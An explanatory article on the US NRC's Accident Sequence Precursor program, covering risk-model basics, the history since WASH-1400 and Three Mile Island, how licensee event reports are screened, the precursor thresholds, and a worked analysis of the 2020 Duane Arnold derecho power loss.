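# Estimating core-damage risk from minor nuclear events with accident sequence precursor analysis

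## Core damage, risk models and the start of the precursor program

Accident sequence precursor analysis estimates how likely nuclear reactors are to have a severe accident by studying the minor faults and upsets that happen far more often. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has run the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program since 1979. Its analysts read the reports that plants must file when something goes wrong. They pick out the events that could have led to severe damage to the reactor core if further equipment had failed, and calculate the probability of that outcome. An event counts as a precursor if this probability passes a set threshold.

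Large American power reactors have had only one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. One case is too few to estimate a frequency from, so analysts have to combine what plants report with a model of how their safety equipment works and fails.

### Why a shut-down reactor still needs cooling

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in ceramic pellets, which sit in thin metal tubes inside a steel vessel full of water. American commercial plants use two main types of reactor. In a pressurized water reactor, the water stays liquid under high pressure and passes its heat to a second circuit, which makes steam for the turbine. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils in the vessel.

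Operators or automatic circuits can stop the splitting of atoms within seconds by driving control rods into the core, a step called a reactor trip or scram. But the core keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full risk calculation for nuclear power plants, put this decay heat at about 7 percent of the previous operating power just after shutdown. That is more than 200 megawatts for the typical plant of the time, which produced 3,200 megawatts of heat. Decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly, and it will boil away the water around the core unless pumps replace the water or another system removes the heat.

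When the fuel loses its water, it heats up. The metal tubes fail and release radioactive gas, and at about 5,000°F (roughly 2,800°C) the pellets melt. Pellets hold about 98 percent of their radioactivity as long as they stay cool, which is why reactor safety depends so heavily on preventing the fuel from overheating. Core damage means overheating that severely damages the fuel, whether or not the whole core melts or any radioactivity leaves the building. The 1975 study used the narrower term "core melt" and assumed that every accident path ended in either a complete melt or no melt.

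To prevent core damage, a plant must stop the chain reaction, keep water over the fuel and remove the decay heat. Engineers call these jobs safety functions. Plants have emergency core cooling systems to keep the fuel covered, with high-pressure pumps mainly for small leaks and low-pressure pumps mainly for large ones. In a pressurized water reactor, decay heat normally goes to the second circuit, which needs a steady supply of water ("feedwater"). Auxiliary feedwater pumps stand by in case the main ones stop. Much of this equipment runs on electricity from the grid or, if the grid fails, from diesel generators on the site. Designers install duplicates so that one broken pump does not disable a whole function. The containment building, a nearly leaktight shell around the reactor, limits how much radioactive material escapes after the core is damaged.

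### How a risk model counts accidents

A risk model starts with an initiating event, an upset that the safety systems must respond to. Analysts sort most initiating events into two groups, loss-of-coolant accidents and transients. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe, valve or vessel opens and the cooling water escapes. A transient is any other condition that requires the reactor to shut down. Many transients are ordinary, such as the loss of power from transmission lines.

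To work out what could follow an initiating event, analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that branches on the success or failure of each safety function. The NRC study team used the example of a large pipe break, in which water rushes out of the reactor. The first branch is whether the plant has electric power. Without it, the emergency pumps cannot run and the core melts. If the plant has power, the next branch is whether emergency cooling works. If it does, the core survives and the rest of the tree covers only small releases. If it fails, the core melts, and the remaining branches cover whether sprays and filters remove radioactivity from the air and whether the containment stays tight. Analysts can drop many paths that look possible on paper because some failures rule out later successes, as when a loss of power disables the sprays.

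Each branch then needs a probability. Most safety systems are usually on standby, so analysts use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails when needed. If a pump has failed to start in 2 of 400 attempts, its estimated probability might be 0.005. Whole systems fail too rarely to estimate this way, so the study team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to the pumps, valves, wires and human mistakes that could cause it. Most systems had estimated failure probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per demand.

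Frequencies of accidents need a unit of exposure, and the usual one is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year. A hundred reactors that run for a year add a hundred reactor-years. The frequency of one accident sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure along the branch:

sequence frequency = initiating events per reactor-year × P(first failure) × P(second failure, given the first) × …

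If a plant loses grid power once in ten years, its diesel generators all fail on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions, and the crew then fails to restore power in time on 1 occasion in 20, the expected frequency of this sequence is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 per million reactor-years. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage, which gives the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. Analysts call the whole analysis a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

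This arithmetic is attractive because it gives a figure for events nobody has seen. The study team's example was a coin that comes up heads fifty times in a row, which no one has ever watched happen but which has a calculated chance of about 1 in 10¹⁵. Unlike coin flips, pump failures are often not independent. Two pumps may share a power supply, a design flaw or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both, and then the second is much more likely to fail once the first has. The study team called these common mode failures and regarded finding them as central to its work. An analyst who misses one will underestimate the risk, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

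### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Engineers had already tried, with little success, to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), describes two attempts from the 1960s. One contractor had little operating data and could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate combined judgment with failure data and ranged from 1 in 10⁸ to 1 in 10¹⁶ per reactor-year, which regulatory staff thought useless. In practice, people assumed a figure of one in a million.

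In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a more rigorous study of reactor accident risk. About 60 people worked on it for three years, at a cost of about four million dollars. They combined event trees with fault trees, used one pressurized water reactor and one boiling water reactor to represent the whole industry, and traced roughly 1,000 sequences that ended in a melted core. The NRC, which had by then taken over as regulator, published the study in October 1975 as WASH-1400.

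The NRC team estimated a core-melt frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 20,000, with an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The central estimate averaged the figures for the pressurized reactor (6 × 10⁻⁵) and the boiling one (3 × 10⁻⁵). For the 100 reactors that planners expected by about 1980, it implied one core melt every 200 years. The estimate was fifty times the one in a million per reactor-year that many had assumed, because most of the risk came from small leaks and transients, which looked manageable until a second or third thing went wrong. Large pipe breaks, the accident that regulators had worried about most, contributed only about a tenth of the total.

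Rasmussen's team argued that the core-damage frequency should be below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, because almost 2,000 reactor-years of commercial and military operation had passed without an accident that affected the public. This inference is fair but weak. Taken at face value, a record of 2,000 clean reactor-years would occur about 90 percent of the time if the true frequency were the study's estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and more than half the time if it were the study's upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The operating record could therefore rule out very bad reactors but could barely distinguish good ones from mediocre ones.

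The study met fierce criticism, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow, though they could not say by how much. The reasons included thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of failures with a shared cause. They were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human action added as little risk as the study claimed. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence that the likelihood of core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

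Not everyone accepted that the figure might be wrong in either direction. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor report by Science Applications, Inc., compared this review with earlier industry critiques and concluded that the study had most likely overstated the frequency by a factor of 12. It also found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, which supports the reviewers on the point they cared most about. The company was not a disinterested judge, because it had supplied analysts to Rasmussen's team.

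The reviewers' most relevant remark, made almost in passing, was that accident sequences and their precursors found at working plants should "be subjected to the kind of analysis contained in WASH-1400".

### Why near misses are attractive evidence

The case for that advice is mostly a matter of numbers. If a core melts once in 20,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors must run for two centuries to produce a single example, and a statistician would want several. Lost grid connections, pumps that will not start and valves that stick turn up every year. Each of these is a real plant going some distance down a branch of the event tree, and it supplies a fact where the model had an assumption. In symbols:

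accident frequency = frequency of the precursor × P(the remaining failures, given the precursor)

Operating records supply the first factor. The second still has to come from a model, but the model no longer has to estimate the probability of failures that have already happened, including any that happened together from an unsuspected common cause.

Near misses can also reveal accident sequences that the model left out. An event tree contains only the sequences that its analysts thought of, and Lewis and colleagues held that such trees can never be complete in a mathematical sense. They expected the missing sequences to add little to the total risk, but this had to be checked against what happened at real plants. The weakness of the approach is that it still relies on the model for the failures that did not happen, and counting observed failures will not correct the model's errors about them.

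### Three Mile Island and the start at Oak Ridge

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979 the main feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurized water reactor near Harrisburg. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam, and the reactor shut down as designed. The valve then stuck open. Closed valves also blocked the auxiliary feedwater for the first eight minutes. A control room lamp showed only that the relief valve had been signaled to close, and the operators thought it had shut. The emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because the water level was high in the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in the circuit, and they concluded that the circuit was too full. Water escaped for more than two hours before someone closed a second valve in the same line. By then the top of the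 core was coming out of the water, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

The Three Mile Island accident involved a transient, a small leak and human error, all of which WASH-1400 had ranked high as contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. A more direct warning had come in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

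The precursor program began less than three months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, date the NRC's order to 7 June 1979 and the start of work to 15 June, at the Nuclear Safety Information Center of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The idea may well predate the accident, which probably added urgency to an existing plan. Minarick and Kukielka give the 1978 advice on precursors as the reason for the program, and the preface to their report puts the start "early in 1979". The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) also credits the Rogovin inquiry, the agency's special investigation of Three Mile Island, which called for a systematic review of operating experience across the industry. But that inquiry reported in January 1980, when the work at Oak Ridge was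 already half a year old.

The first models were crude. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes two standard sets of event trees, one for each reactor type, that covered four initiating events: loss of main feedwater, loss of grid power, a small loss-of-coolant accident and a steam line break. To estimate branch probabilities, the analysts divided the number of failures in the operating record by an estimate of how often tests and real upsets had required each function. They allowed only roughly for differences between plants, which was acceptable because they wanted an industry-wide figure. Their first report, published in June 1982, drew on event reports that plants had sent to the regulator since 1969. It estimated the frequency of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, at least thirty times the WASH-1400 frequency for core melt.

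## How event reports are screened for precursors

Analysts at Oak Ridge began with a ten-year backlog of reports. Today the NRC works through reports as plants file them, in three stages: a first reading against fixed criteria, a review by a risk analyst, and a detailed calculation for the few events that need one.

A report from the Waterford plant in Louisiana shows how this works. On 21 March 2024 a main transformer failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped. The fire also wrecked a startup transformer, which supplies the plant with grid power, so one set of safety equipment ran on its diesel generator. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. Meanwhile the feedwater valves had switched to manual mode and let in too much water. This cooled the reactor, and its pressure fell far enough to trigger an emergency cooling signal, though the pressure recovered before the pumps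 injected any water.

### What plants must report

A plant's licensee, the company that holds its operating license, must send the NRC a licensee event report (LER) within 60 days of discovering certain kinds of events. Waterford's report is dated 16 May, 56 days after the fire.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires licensees to report events such as unplanned reactor trips, fires or natural events that threaten the plant's safety, and unplanned starts of emergency cooling, auxiliary feedwater or emergency diesel generators. Licensees must also report any condition that could have stopped a safety system from working, and breaches of the plant's Technical Specifications, the part of the license that states which equipment must work and how long each item may be out of service.

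The report must describe the event clearly enough for a reader who knows reactors but not this particular plant. It must identify the equipment already out of service when the event began, the cause of each failure if known, and any other equipment that could have done the same job. The last item matters most for precursor analysis because an event's score depends on what was still working.

Licensees filed 3,861 reports in 1981 and 370 in fiscal year 2013, according to *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* (Lochbaum, 2015), an explainer for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Lochbaum attributed most of the drop to looser reporting rules.

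### The first reading

The Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor to the NRC, reads the reports first, as part of a wider review that also supplies other NRC data. It does not read security-related reports, which are outside the program. The NRC first drew up the screening criteria in 1988 and has revised them since. A report goes forward if it meets any one of them:

- The reactor had an unplanned scram with complications, such as control rods that failed to insert, a safety-related electrical circuit that lost power, an emergency cooling signal, or important pumps that were out for maintenance at the time.
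- The reactor scrammed and the event involved a recognized starting point for core damage. Examples are a full or partial loss of offsite power, a loss-of-coolant accident, a ruptured steam generator tube, and the loss of the condenser, which normally turns the turbine's steam back into water and carries away its heat.
- At least one train of a key safety system could not do its job. A train is one of several duplicate sets of equipment. The systems include emergency cooling, auxiliary feedwater, emergency power, cooling water for safety equipment, and the relief valves on the reactor circuit.
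- The reviewer judges from experience that the event could have led to core damage.
- The licensee's own risk calculation gives a probability of core damage of at least one in a million.

Licensees filed 165 event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The initial screening removed 141 (85 percent) and left 24 for analysts to review. Waterford's report went forward on 29 May because of the emergency cooling signal.

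Analysts later rejected 16 of those 24. Thirteen of the 16 had gone forward because a safety system had failed or been impaired, two on the reviewer's judgment, and one, Waterford's, as a complicated scram. Reviewers rarely rely on their own judgment, but it can catch problems that the fixed criteria leave out. Nobody calculates a probability for reports rejected at this stage. The NRC assumes, without measuring their contribution, that they add little to the total risk.

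### Two thresholds

An analyst must then decide whether the event was serious enough to count as a precursor. A cutoff is necessary because almost any fault could precede core damage if enough other things went wrong. Lochbaum gave the example of a burned-out office light bulb, which would qualify if analysts could pair it with a ruptured reactor vessel.

The NRC sorts events into two types and measures each differently. One type is the degraded condition, in which safety equipment failed or was impaired for a time but no initiating event occurred. For these events, the analyst calculates ΔCDP, the increase in core damage probability over the time the fault lasted. The event is a precursor if ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million).

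If an initiating event occurred, such as a reactor trip or a loss of offsite power, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which is the chance that the event, as it happened, would have ended in core damage. If a trip coincided with failed equipment, the analyst should calculate both measures and keep the higher.

The threshold for initiating events varies from plant to plant. For each plant, the NRC's analysts calculate the CCDP for two standard upsets, a loss of main feedwater and a loss of the condenser, assuming that the crew cannot restore either one and that all the safety equipment works. The plant's threshold is the largest of these two results and 10⁻⁶. Since 1988, this rule has kept ordinary trips, in which no safety equipment fails, off the list of precursors.

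For the Waterford fire, the analyst modeled a reactor trip with the startup transformer lost and got a CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶. This is below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire was not a precursor. Four months later, on 24 July 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas plant lost its offsite power. The reactor tripped, and the diesel generators and auxiliary feedwater pumps started. The NRC put the CCDP at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and counted the event as a precursor, so South Texas's threshold can be no higher than that.

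The event with the lower probability of core damage therefore counted as a precursor and the other did not. With a single cutoff of 10⁻⁶, both would have counted. The rule makes sense if the aim is to find events that were unusual for the plant where they happened. It makes plants harder to compare, because a plant where a routine loss of feedwater is more dangerous gets a higher threshold, so a trip there has to be more dangerous to count. It also treats the two types of event unequally at the same plant. At Waterford, the threshold is 10⁻⁶ for a broken pump and 18 times as high for a trip.

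A precursor is called important if its CCDP or ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁴, and significant if it is at least 10⁻³. The NRC includes significant precursors in its annual reports to Congress.

### The analyst's review and the detailed analysis

Most candidate events do not need a full calculation. The analyst can make pessimistic assumptions, for example that a weakened pump would not have worked at all, and run a quick calculation with the NRC's risk model of the plant, called a SPAR model. If the result is still below the threshold, the event is not a precursor.

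Analysts can also reject an event by reasoning that the impaired equipment could still have done its job. At Dresden 2 in Illinois, staff found a pocket of air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system, but engineers evaluated the system and concluded that it would still have worked. The licensee later withdrew its report.

Analysts may also reject a report because the fault lasted for less time than the Technical Specifications allow. At Hatch 2 in Georgia, an electronic fault shut off the same kind of system for about four hours, against a limit of 14 days. This second argument is weaker, because an outage limit is a licensing rule and does not measure risk. Analysts sometimes check it by running the risk model. At Calvert Cliffs 1 in Maryland, a failed part would have disconnected a diesel generator during an emergency. The fault lasted nine days against a limit of 14, which was enough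 to reject it, but the analyst also ran the model and got a ΔCDP of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the threshold. The model left out fires and floods inside the plant, but the analyst did not expect them to change the conclusion.

If neither a quick calculation nor an argument settles the matter, the analyst does a detailed analysis by altering the SPAR model to match what happened and recalculating the risk. Of the 16 rejected reports in 2024, only one, on two faulty steam relief valves at South Texas 1, led to a published detailed analysis.

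A second analyst and the branch chief check every decision about a candidate, including rejections. Results above the threshold also go to division management and then to the licensee, which has 30 days to comment on the assumptions. The licensee knows the plant best but benefits from a low score, so it helps that the NRC publishes the detailed analyses.

Lochbaum doubted that the effort was worthwhile. He argued that the analyses took so long that plants and regulators had already identified the necessary repairs, and he knew of no case in which one had revealed a new problem. The NRC says it has become much faster in the past few years, and an analyst settled the Waterford case two days after receiving it. Lochbaum's objection concerns the program's value for fixing plants, but even a slow analysis is useful for estimating how often accidents should happen.

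### When an inspection grade replaces the analysis

In 2024 the eight reports that remained after review produced nine precursors, because one faulty diesel generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania counted once for each of the plant's two reactors. The tenth precursor came from Waterford again. In October a diesel generator there failed a 24-hour test, and the NRC estimated that it had been unable to perform its function for 94 days. The licensee issued no event report, but the program listed the fault because NRC inspectors made a finding against the plant. The finding's grade was still preliminary when the NRC published its list in April 2025.

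Inspectors make a finding when the licensee has fallen short in some way, such as by using a poor maintenance procedure. The NRC calls this a performance deficiency. Its staff then grade the finding by color according to the risk it added:

| Color | Increase in core damage probability | Result in the precursor program |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Precursor |
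| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Precursor |
| Red | 10⁻⁴ or more | Important precursor |

Since 2006 the program has accepted the grades given to inspection findings in place of its own analysis where it can, to avoid duplicate work. Inspection findings produced eight of the ten precursors in 2024 and 51 percent of those in the decade to 2024. Six of the 16 rejections in 2024 were also based on a Green grade.

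The NRC's public page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes three situations in which analysts may not use the color grade from an inspection. If the reactor tripped, they need a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), which inspection grading does not normally produce. If inspectors found no performance deficiency, there is no grade. If other equipment was out of service at the same time for a separate reason, the grade usually leaves it out, because inspectors assess one deficiency at a time.

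A diesel generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee in 2023 shows why the second exception matters. The NRC provisionally graded it worse than Green. After reviewing the licensee's evaluation, it accepted that no performance deficiency had caused the failure, and the finding lapsed. The failure had still made the generator unavailable, so the precursor analysts did their own calculation. They got a ΔCDP of 10⁻⁵ for one reactor and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, so both counted as precursors.

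The NRC does not always follow the first exception. Its 2024 list classifies a reactor trip at South Texas 2 on 12 May as an initiating event, but the recorded result is a White finding. The annual report does not explain why.

Colors are also less precise than probabilities. White covers a tenfold range, and the 2024 list gives an actual probability for only two of its ten precursors, one of them preliminary. This is enough to count precursors but not to add up their probabilities. The use of colors may also change, since Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) lists the oversight program behind them among those the NRC has recently been overhauling.

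### Outages that overlap

Plants rely on duplicate equipment, so two faults at once can be much worse than the same two faults a month apart. If a plant has two diesel generators that each fail to start once in 50 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 2,500 attempts. If one is already broken, the plant will have no working generator once in 50 attempts.

The NRC calls overlapping outages "windowed" events. Many are discovered only afterwards, because standby equipment can be broken for weeks before anyone tries to use it. In one of the NRC's examples, a diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it had not been working since it passed the previous one. During that month, the other diesel generator was out for five days of planned maintenance. The analyst has to score those five days with both generators unavailable and the rest of the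 month with one unavailable. Similarly, if a reactor trips without trouble and a standby pump fails its test 20 days later, the pump may well have been broken on the day of the trip.

How long outages overlap also matters. On 13 May 2024 an operator at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one train of the system that removes decay heat, while the other train was out for maintenance. The plant lost the whole function for only four minutes, and the inspection grade was Green.

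To find overlaps, analysts search the plant's other event reports, going back at most a year. On 24 October 2024, the NRC finished a first evaluation of five reports from the two reactors at South Texas, most of them about failed chilled-water equipment. The plant then reported that a pressurizer relief valve in Unit 1 had been inoperable for up to a year. That period overlapped with the earlier faults, so the analysts evaluated them again together with the valve. Their preliminary ΔCDP for the valve event was 3 × 10⁻⁶, which made it a precursor. The NRC does not normally reopen a finished analysis, so analysts have to find the overlap when they analyze the later report, which they do only if it passes the first reading.

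Some overlaps between equipment failures never appear in any event report. Licensees do not have to report the failure of a single component as a threat to a safety function if duplicate equipment in the same system was available. For example, a plant files no report if one auxiliary feedwater pump breaks while the other works and the crew repairs it within the time allowed. If a diesel generator had a hidden fault during the same days, the analyst who reads the diesel report may never learn about the pump and would then underestimate the risk from the diesel fault. Analysts look for such overlaps by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional risk specialists, but the NRC describes this as only a partial remedy.

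Two things limit the error from overlapping equipment outages that go unreported. Licensees must still report any outage that runs past its allowed time and any single cause that disables two trains of a safety system or trains in several systems, so most unreported overlaps should be short and coincidental. The SPAR models also include an average probability that a given pump is broken or under maintenance, which accounts for coincidences across many events even when it is wrong for a particular one. These protections are weakest when two failures share a cause that the licensee has not recognized, because each failure then looks like an isolated fault that need not be reported.

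## Calculating the core-damage probability of one event

The arithmetic of a detailed analysis is simple. Most of the work is deciding what to change in the plant's Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model before running it again, and those decisions are also the most open to dispute.

### The plant's risk model

The program's first analysts had two standard sets of event trees. As of 2024, there were 67 SPAR models, which covered every operating plant in the country (Coyne, 2024, *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities*). Each model contains a failure probability for each pump, valve, generator and operator action, and all the models follow the same conventions. Their estimates of how soon grid power returns and how often failures share a cause are detailed because the NRC's analysts adjust them so often.

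The failure probabilities are averages for the whole industry. A plant that neglects its diesel generators is therefore assigned the same failure probability as one that looks after them, and the analysis will tend to underestimate the risk of its events. Where it can, the NRC compares the models with the licensees' own risk assessments to see how much the averages matter. The models can also fall behind changes at the plants. At six updates a year, a full round takes eleven years, and in 2024 the NRC was trying to raise the number to twelve a year.

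### Why observed successes earn no credit

The analyst models equipment that failed during the event as failed. Everything else keeps its ordinary failure probability, even if it worked during the event. Suppose a plant loses grid power, one of its two diesel generators does not start, and the other runs until the power returns. The analyst sets the grid and the first generator to failed, and gives the second generator its ordinary chance of failing.

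Precursor analysis estimates how often core damage would follow if the same upset struck the same plant many times, with the same equipment broken each time. The analyst therefore takes the observed failures as given but allows for the chance that equipment that worked, such as the second generator, could have failed. If the analyst treated every observed success as certain, the equipment that saved the core would always save it, and every event short of an accident would score zero.

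A generator that has just run for a day in a real emergency is probably in good order, so one can still object that resetting its failure probability to an industry average discards this evidence. Successful starts and runs do count in the industry data behind that average, but a single success barely changes it, while a single failure can raise the score of its event a hundredfold. This unequal treatment matters more when analysts add up many scores than when they rank events by severity.

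### The two formulas and an imaginary plant

For an initiating event, the NRC defines the conditional core damage probability as

CCDP = P(core damage | the event)

where "the event" includes the equipment that failed along with it. The analyst gives the upset that occurred a probability of 1 and every other initiating event a probability of 0.

For a degraded condition, nothing has upset the plant yet, so all the initiating events keep their ordinary frequencies. The analyst compares the risk over the time the fault lasted with the risk over the same time without the fault:

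ΔCDP = CDP with the fault − CDP without the fault

CDP is the core damage probability over that time. When the probabilities are small, ΔCDP is very nearly the increase in core damage frequency (CDF) multiplied by the duration of the fault in years. ETSON, a network of European technical safety organisations, describes the same two measures in its guide to analyzing events.

A hypothetical plant loses grid power 0.1 times a year. It has two diesel trains, each of which fails on 1 demand in 100, independently of the other, and it suffers core damage only if both trains fail during a loss of power. Its normal core-damage frequency (CDF) is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵ per year.

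If the plant loses grid power and both trains work, the analyst sets the loss of power to 1 and leaves the trains alone:

CCDP = 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

If one train fails during the loss of power, only the other stands between the plant and core damage:

CCDP = 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 10⁻²

Now suppose that one train is broken for 30 days and the grid stays up. While the train is out, the CDF is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01, or 10⁻³ per year, a hundred times the normal figure. The fault lasted 30/365 of a year, so

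ΔCDP = (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁵) × 30/365 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁵

The calculated risk from the same broken train is more than a hundred times higher if the grid fails while the train is out of service. The difference reflects the 0.8 percent chance that the grid fails at this plant in any given 30 days. The two measures are therefore consistent, although one starts from an actual upset and the other from a possible one.

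### A windstorm at Duane Arnold

One of the highest core-damage probabilities calculated in recent years was for an event at Duane Arnold, a single-unit boiling water reactor plant in Iowa. Hunter (2021) analyzed the event for the agency in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*. A derecho is a long, fast-moving band of thunderstorms with very strong winds. This one crossed the site on 10 August 2020, with winds above 80 miles per hour for more than 20 minutes, and damaged all six of the plant's connections to offsite power.

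At 12:35 a grid disturbance started both emergency diesel generators, which ran without load. Fourteen minutes later the grid connection failed completely, the reactor tripped, and the generators began powering the safety equipment. A steam-driven pump, which needs no grid power, kept water over the fuel. Relief valves sent the reactor's steam to a pool inside the containment. That evening, debris from the storm clogged a strainer on the cooling water for one generator. Operators opened a bypass, and the generator kept running. The first power line came back at 11:26 the next morning, and grid power reached the safety equipment about 25 hours after the plant had lost it.

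Hunter described thirteen sets of changes to the SPAR model, some correcting it and others adding equipment or crew actions it lacked. He then entered the facts of the event. The table lists the main ones, along with some successes that did not affect the score.

| What happened | What went into the model |
|---|---|
| The storm cut off grid power | Probability 1, and 0 for every other initiating event |
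| The first power line returned after about 23 hours | No grid power for the first 12 hours; a 0.002 chance of none by 24 hours |
| Debris clogged one generator's strainer | Strainer clogged; a 0.001 chance that the crew fails to bypass it |
| The diesel-driven fire pump was out for maintenance | Pump unavailable unless the crew restores it; a 0.1 chance that they fail |
| Both diesel generators ran throughout | Ordinary failure probabilities |
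| Two relief valves opened and closed once each | The ordinary 0.096 chance of sticking open |

The result was a mean CCDP of 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250. Duane Arnold's threshold for an initiating event was 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, so the storm was a precursor by a wide margin. It also qualified as an important precursor, but fell just short of being a significant one.

Analysts break a score down by accident sequence. The four largest sequences at Duane Arnold made up two-thirds of the total, and all began with the failure of both diesel generators, which leaves a plant without alternating current, a condition called station blackout. In the largest (35 percent), both steam-driven pumps also failed and power did not return within half an hour. In the next (15 percent), one steam-driven pump worked and portable generators ran, but the crew could not vent the containment and the grid stayed down for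 12 hours. In the other two, the portable generators failed (10 percent) or the operators did not declare a long blackout, the step that brings the portable equipment into use (8 percent).

None of these equipment failures happened. The storm caused a prolonged loss of grid power, and the rest of the score came from the ordinary chance that the remaining equipment would fail. The precursor program measures how exposed the plant was to core damage, whether or not anyone was at fault, so Duane Arnold could get a high score even though the NRC's inspectors thought the crew had handled the event properly. In its presentation at the *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, the NRC pointed out that the emergency systems had stayed functional and that inspectors had found no violations.

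Hunter attributed much of the risk to the design of the site. Duane Arnold had only two emergency generators and no neighboring reactor to supply power. The NRC (2024) traced a loss of offsite power at South Texas 1 in July 2024 to a fire in the plant's switchyard. That event scored 4 × 10⁻⁶, about 200 times lower than the Duane Arnold event. Each South Texas reactor has three emergency generators, which probably explains part of the difference.

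A CCDP does not include how often the initiating event occurs, so a rare storm with a high CCDP may add less to a plant's yearly risk than a common upset with a lower one. After the derecho, the NRC also looked at other plants that might be vulnerable to high winds, to decide whether it had to act quickly. For these plants, its analysts included the ordinary frequency of weather-related power losses in the calculation.

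### Recovery by the crew

The NRC's handbook for these analyses, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), covers choices such as how to model recovery, shared causes and the duration of a fault. Each choice can substantially change the calculated probability.

Recovery means that the crew restores a lost safety function, often by another route. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the precursor program's early event trees already included the chance that someone would correct a failure. Suppose the crew at the imaginary plant can restore grid power in time four times out of five. The CCDP with one train failed then drops from 10⁻² to 2 × 10⁻³. The NRC has its analysts first calculate a score without the crew's recovery of the important failures, then add the recovery actions that were actually available. The difference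 between the two scores shows how much the plant's safety depends on the crew.

To estimate how often a crew will fail, analysts usually start from standard figures. For the clogged strainer at Duane Arnold, Hunter began with a 0.01 chance that the operators would misjudge the problem and a 0.001 chance that they would make a mistake while fixing it. He assumed they had about an hour for a 15-minute job, and the method let him divide the first figure by 100 because of the extra time. The total chance of failure came to about 0.001. Such numbers come from general rules about human error, because operators haven't been observed bypassing strainers often enough to measure the failure rate directly. The only figure for the fire pump was a rough 0.1, which the NRC regards as typically pessimistic.

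Estimating the chance of restoring grid power took more judgment. The safety equipment at Duane Arnold did not get grid power back until more than 24 hours after the loss, so taken literally, the event would count as a failure to recover by 24 hours. Hunter discussed the question with NRC inspectors and concluded that the crew could have restored power soon after the first line came back, at about 23 hours. He therefore gave them a 0.002 chance of failing to restore it by 24 hours. This seems right, because a crew with two working generators had no reason to hurry, though it replaces what the crew did with what they would have done in a worse situation.

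The largest choice concerned the portable pumps and generators that American plants keep for long blackouts, under a strategy called FLEX. Counting this equipment lowered the score about tenfold. The evidence for how well it works was thin. The SPAR model assumed that portable equipment was as reliable as permanently installed equipment, although preliminary industry data suggested failure rates 2 to 10 times higher, so Hunter tripled the model's figures. The probabilities of human error in using the equipment were placeholders that the model's developers had judged reasonable. He tested these and other assumptions by changing them one at a time:

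| Change in assumption | CCDP |
|---|---|
| None (published result) | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Portable equipment never used | 7.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Portable equipment not used when only the larger steam-driven pump works | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Portable equipment 2 times as likely to fail as installed equipment | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, 5 times as likely | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, 10 times as likely | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Crew errors with portable equipment 5 times as likely | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
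| Crew errors with portable equipment 5 times less likely | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Core damage assumed if no power returns within 72 hours | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
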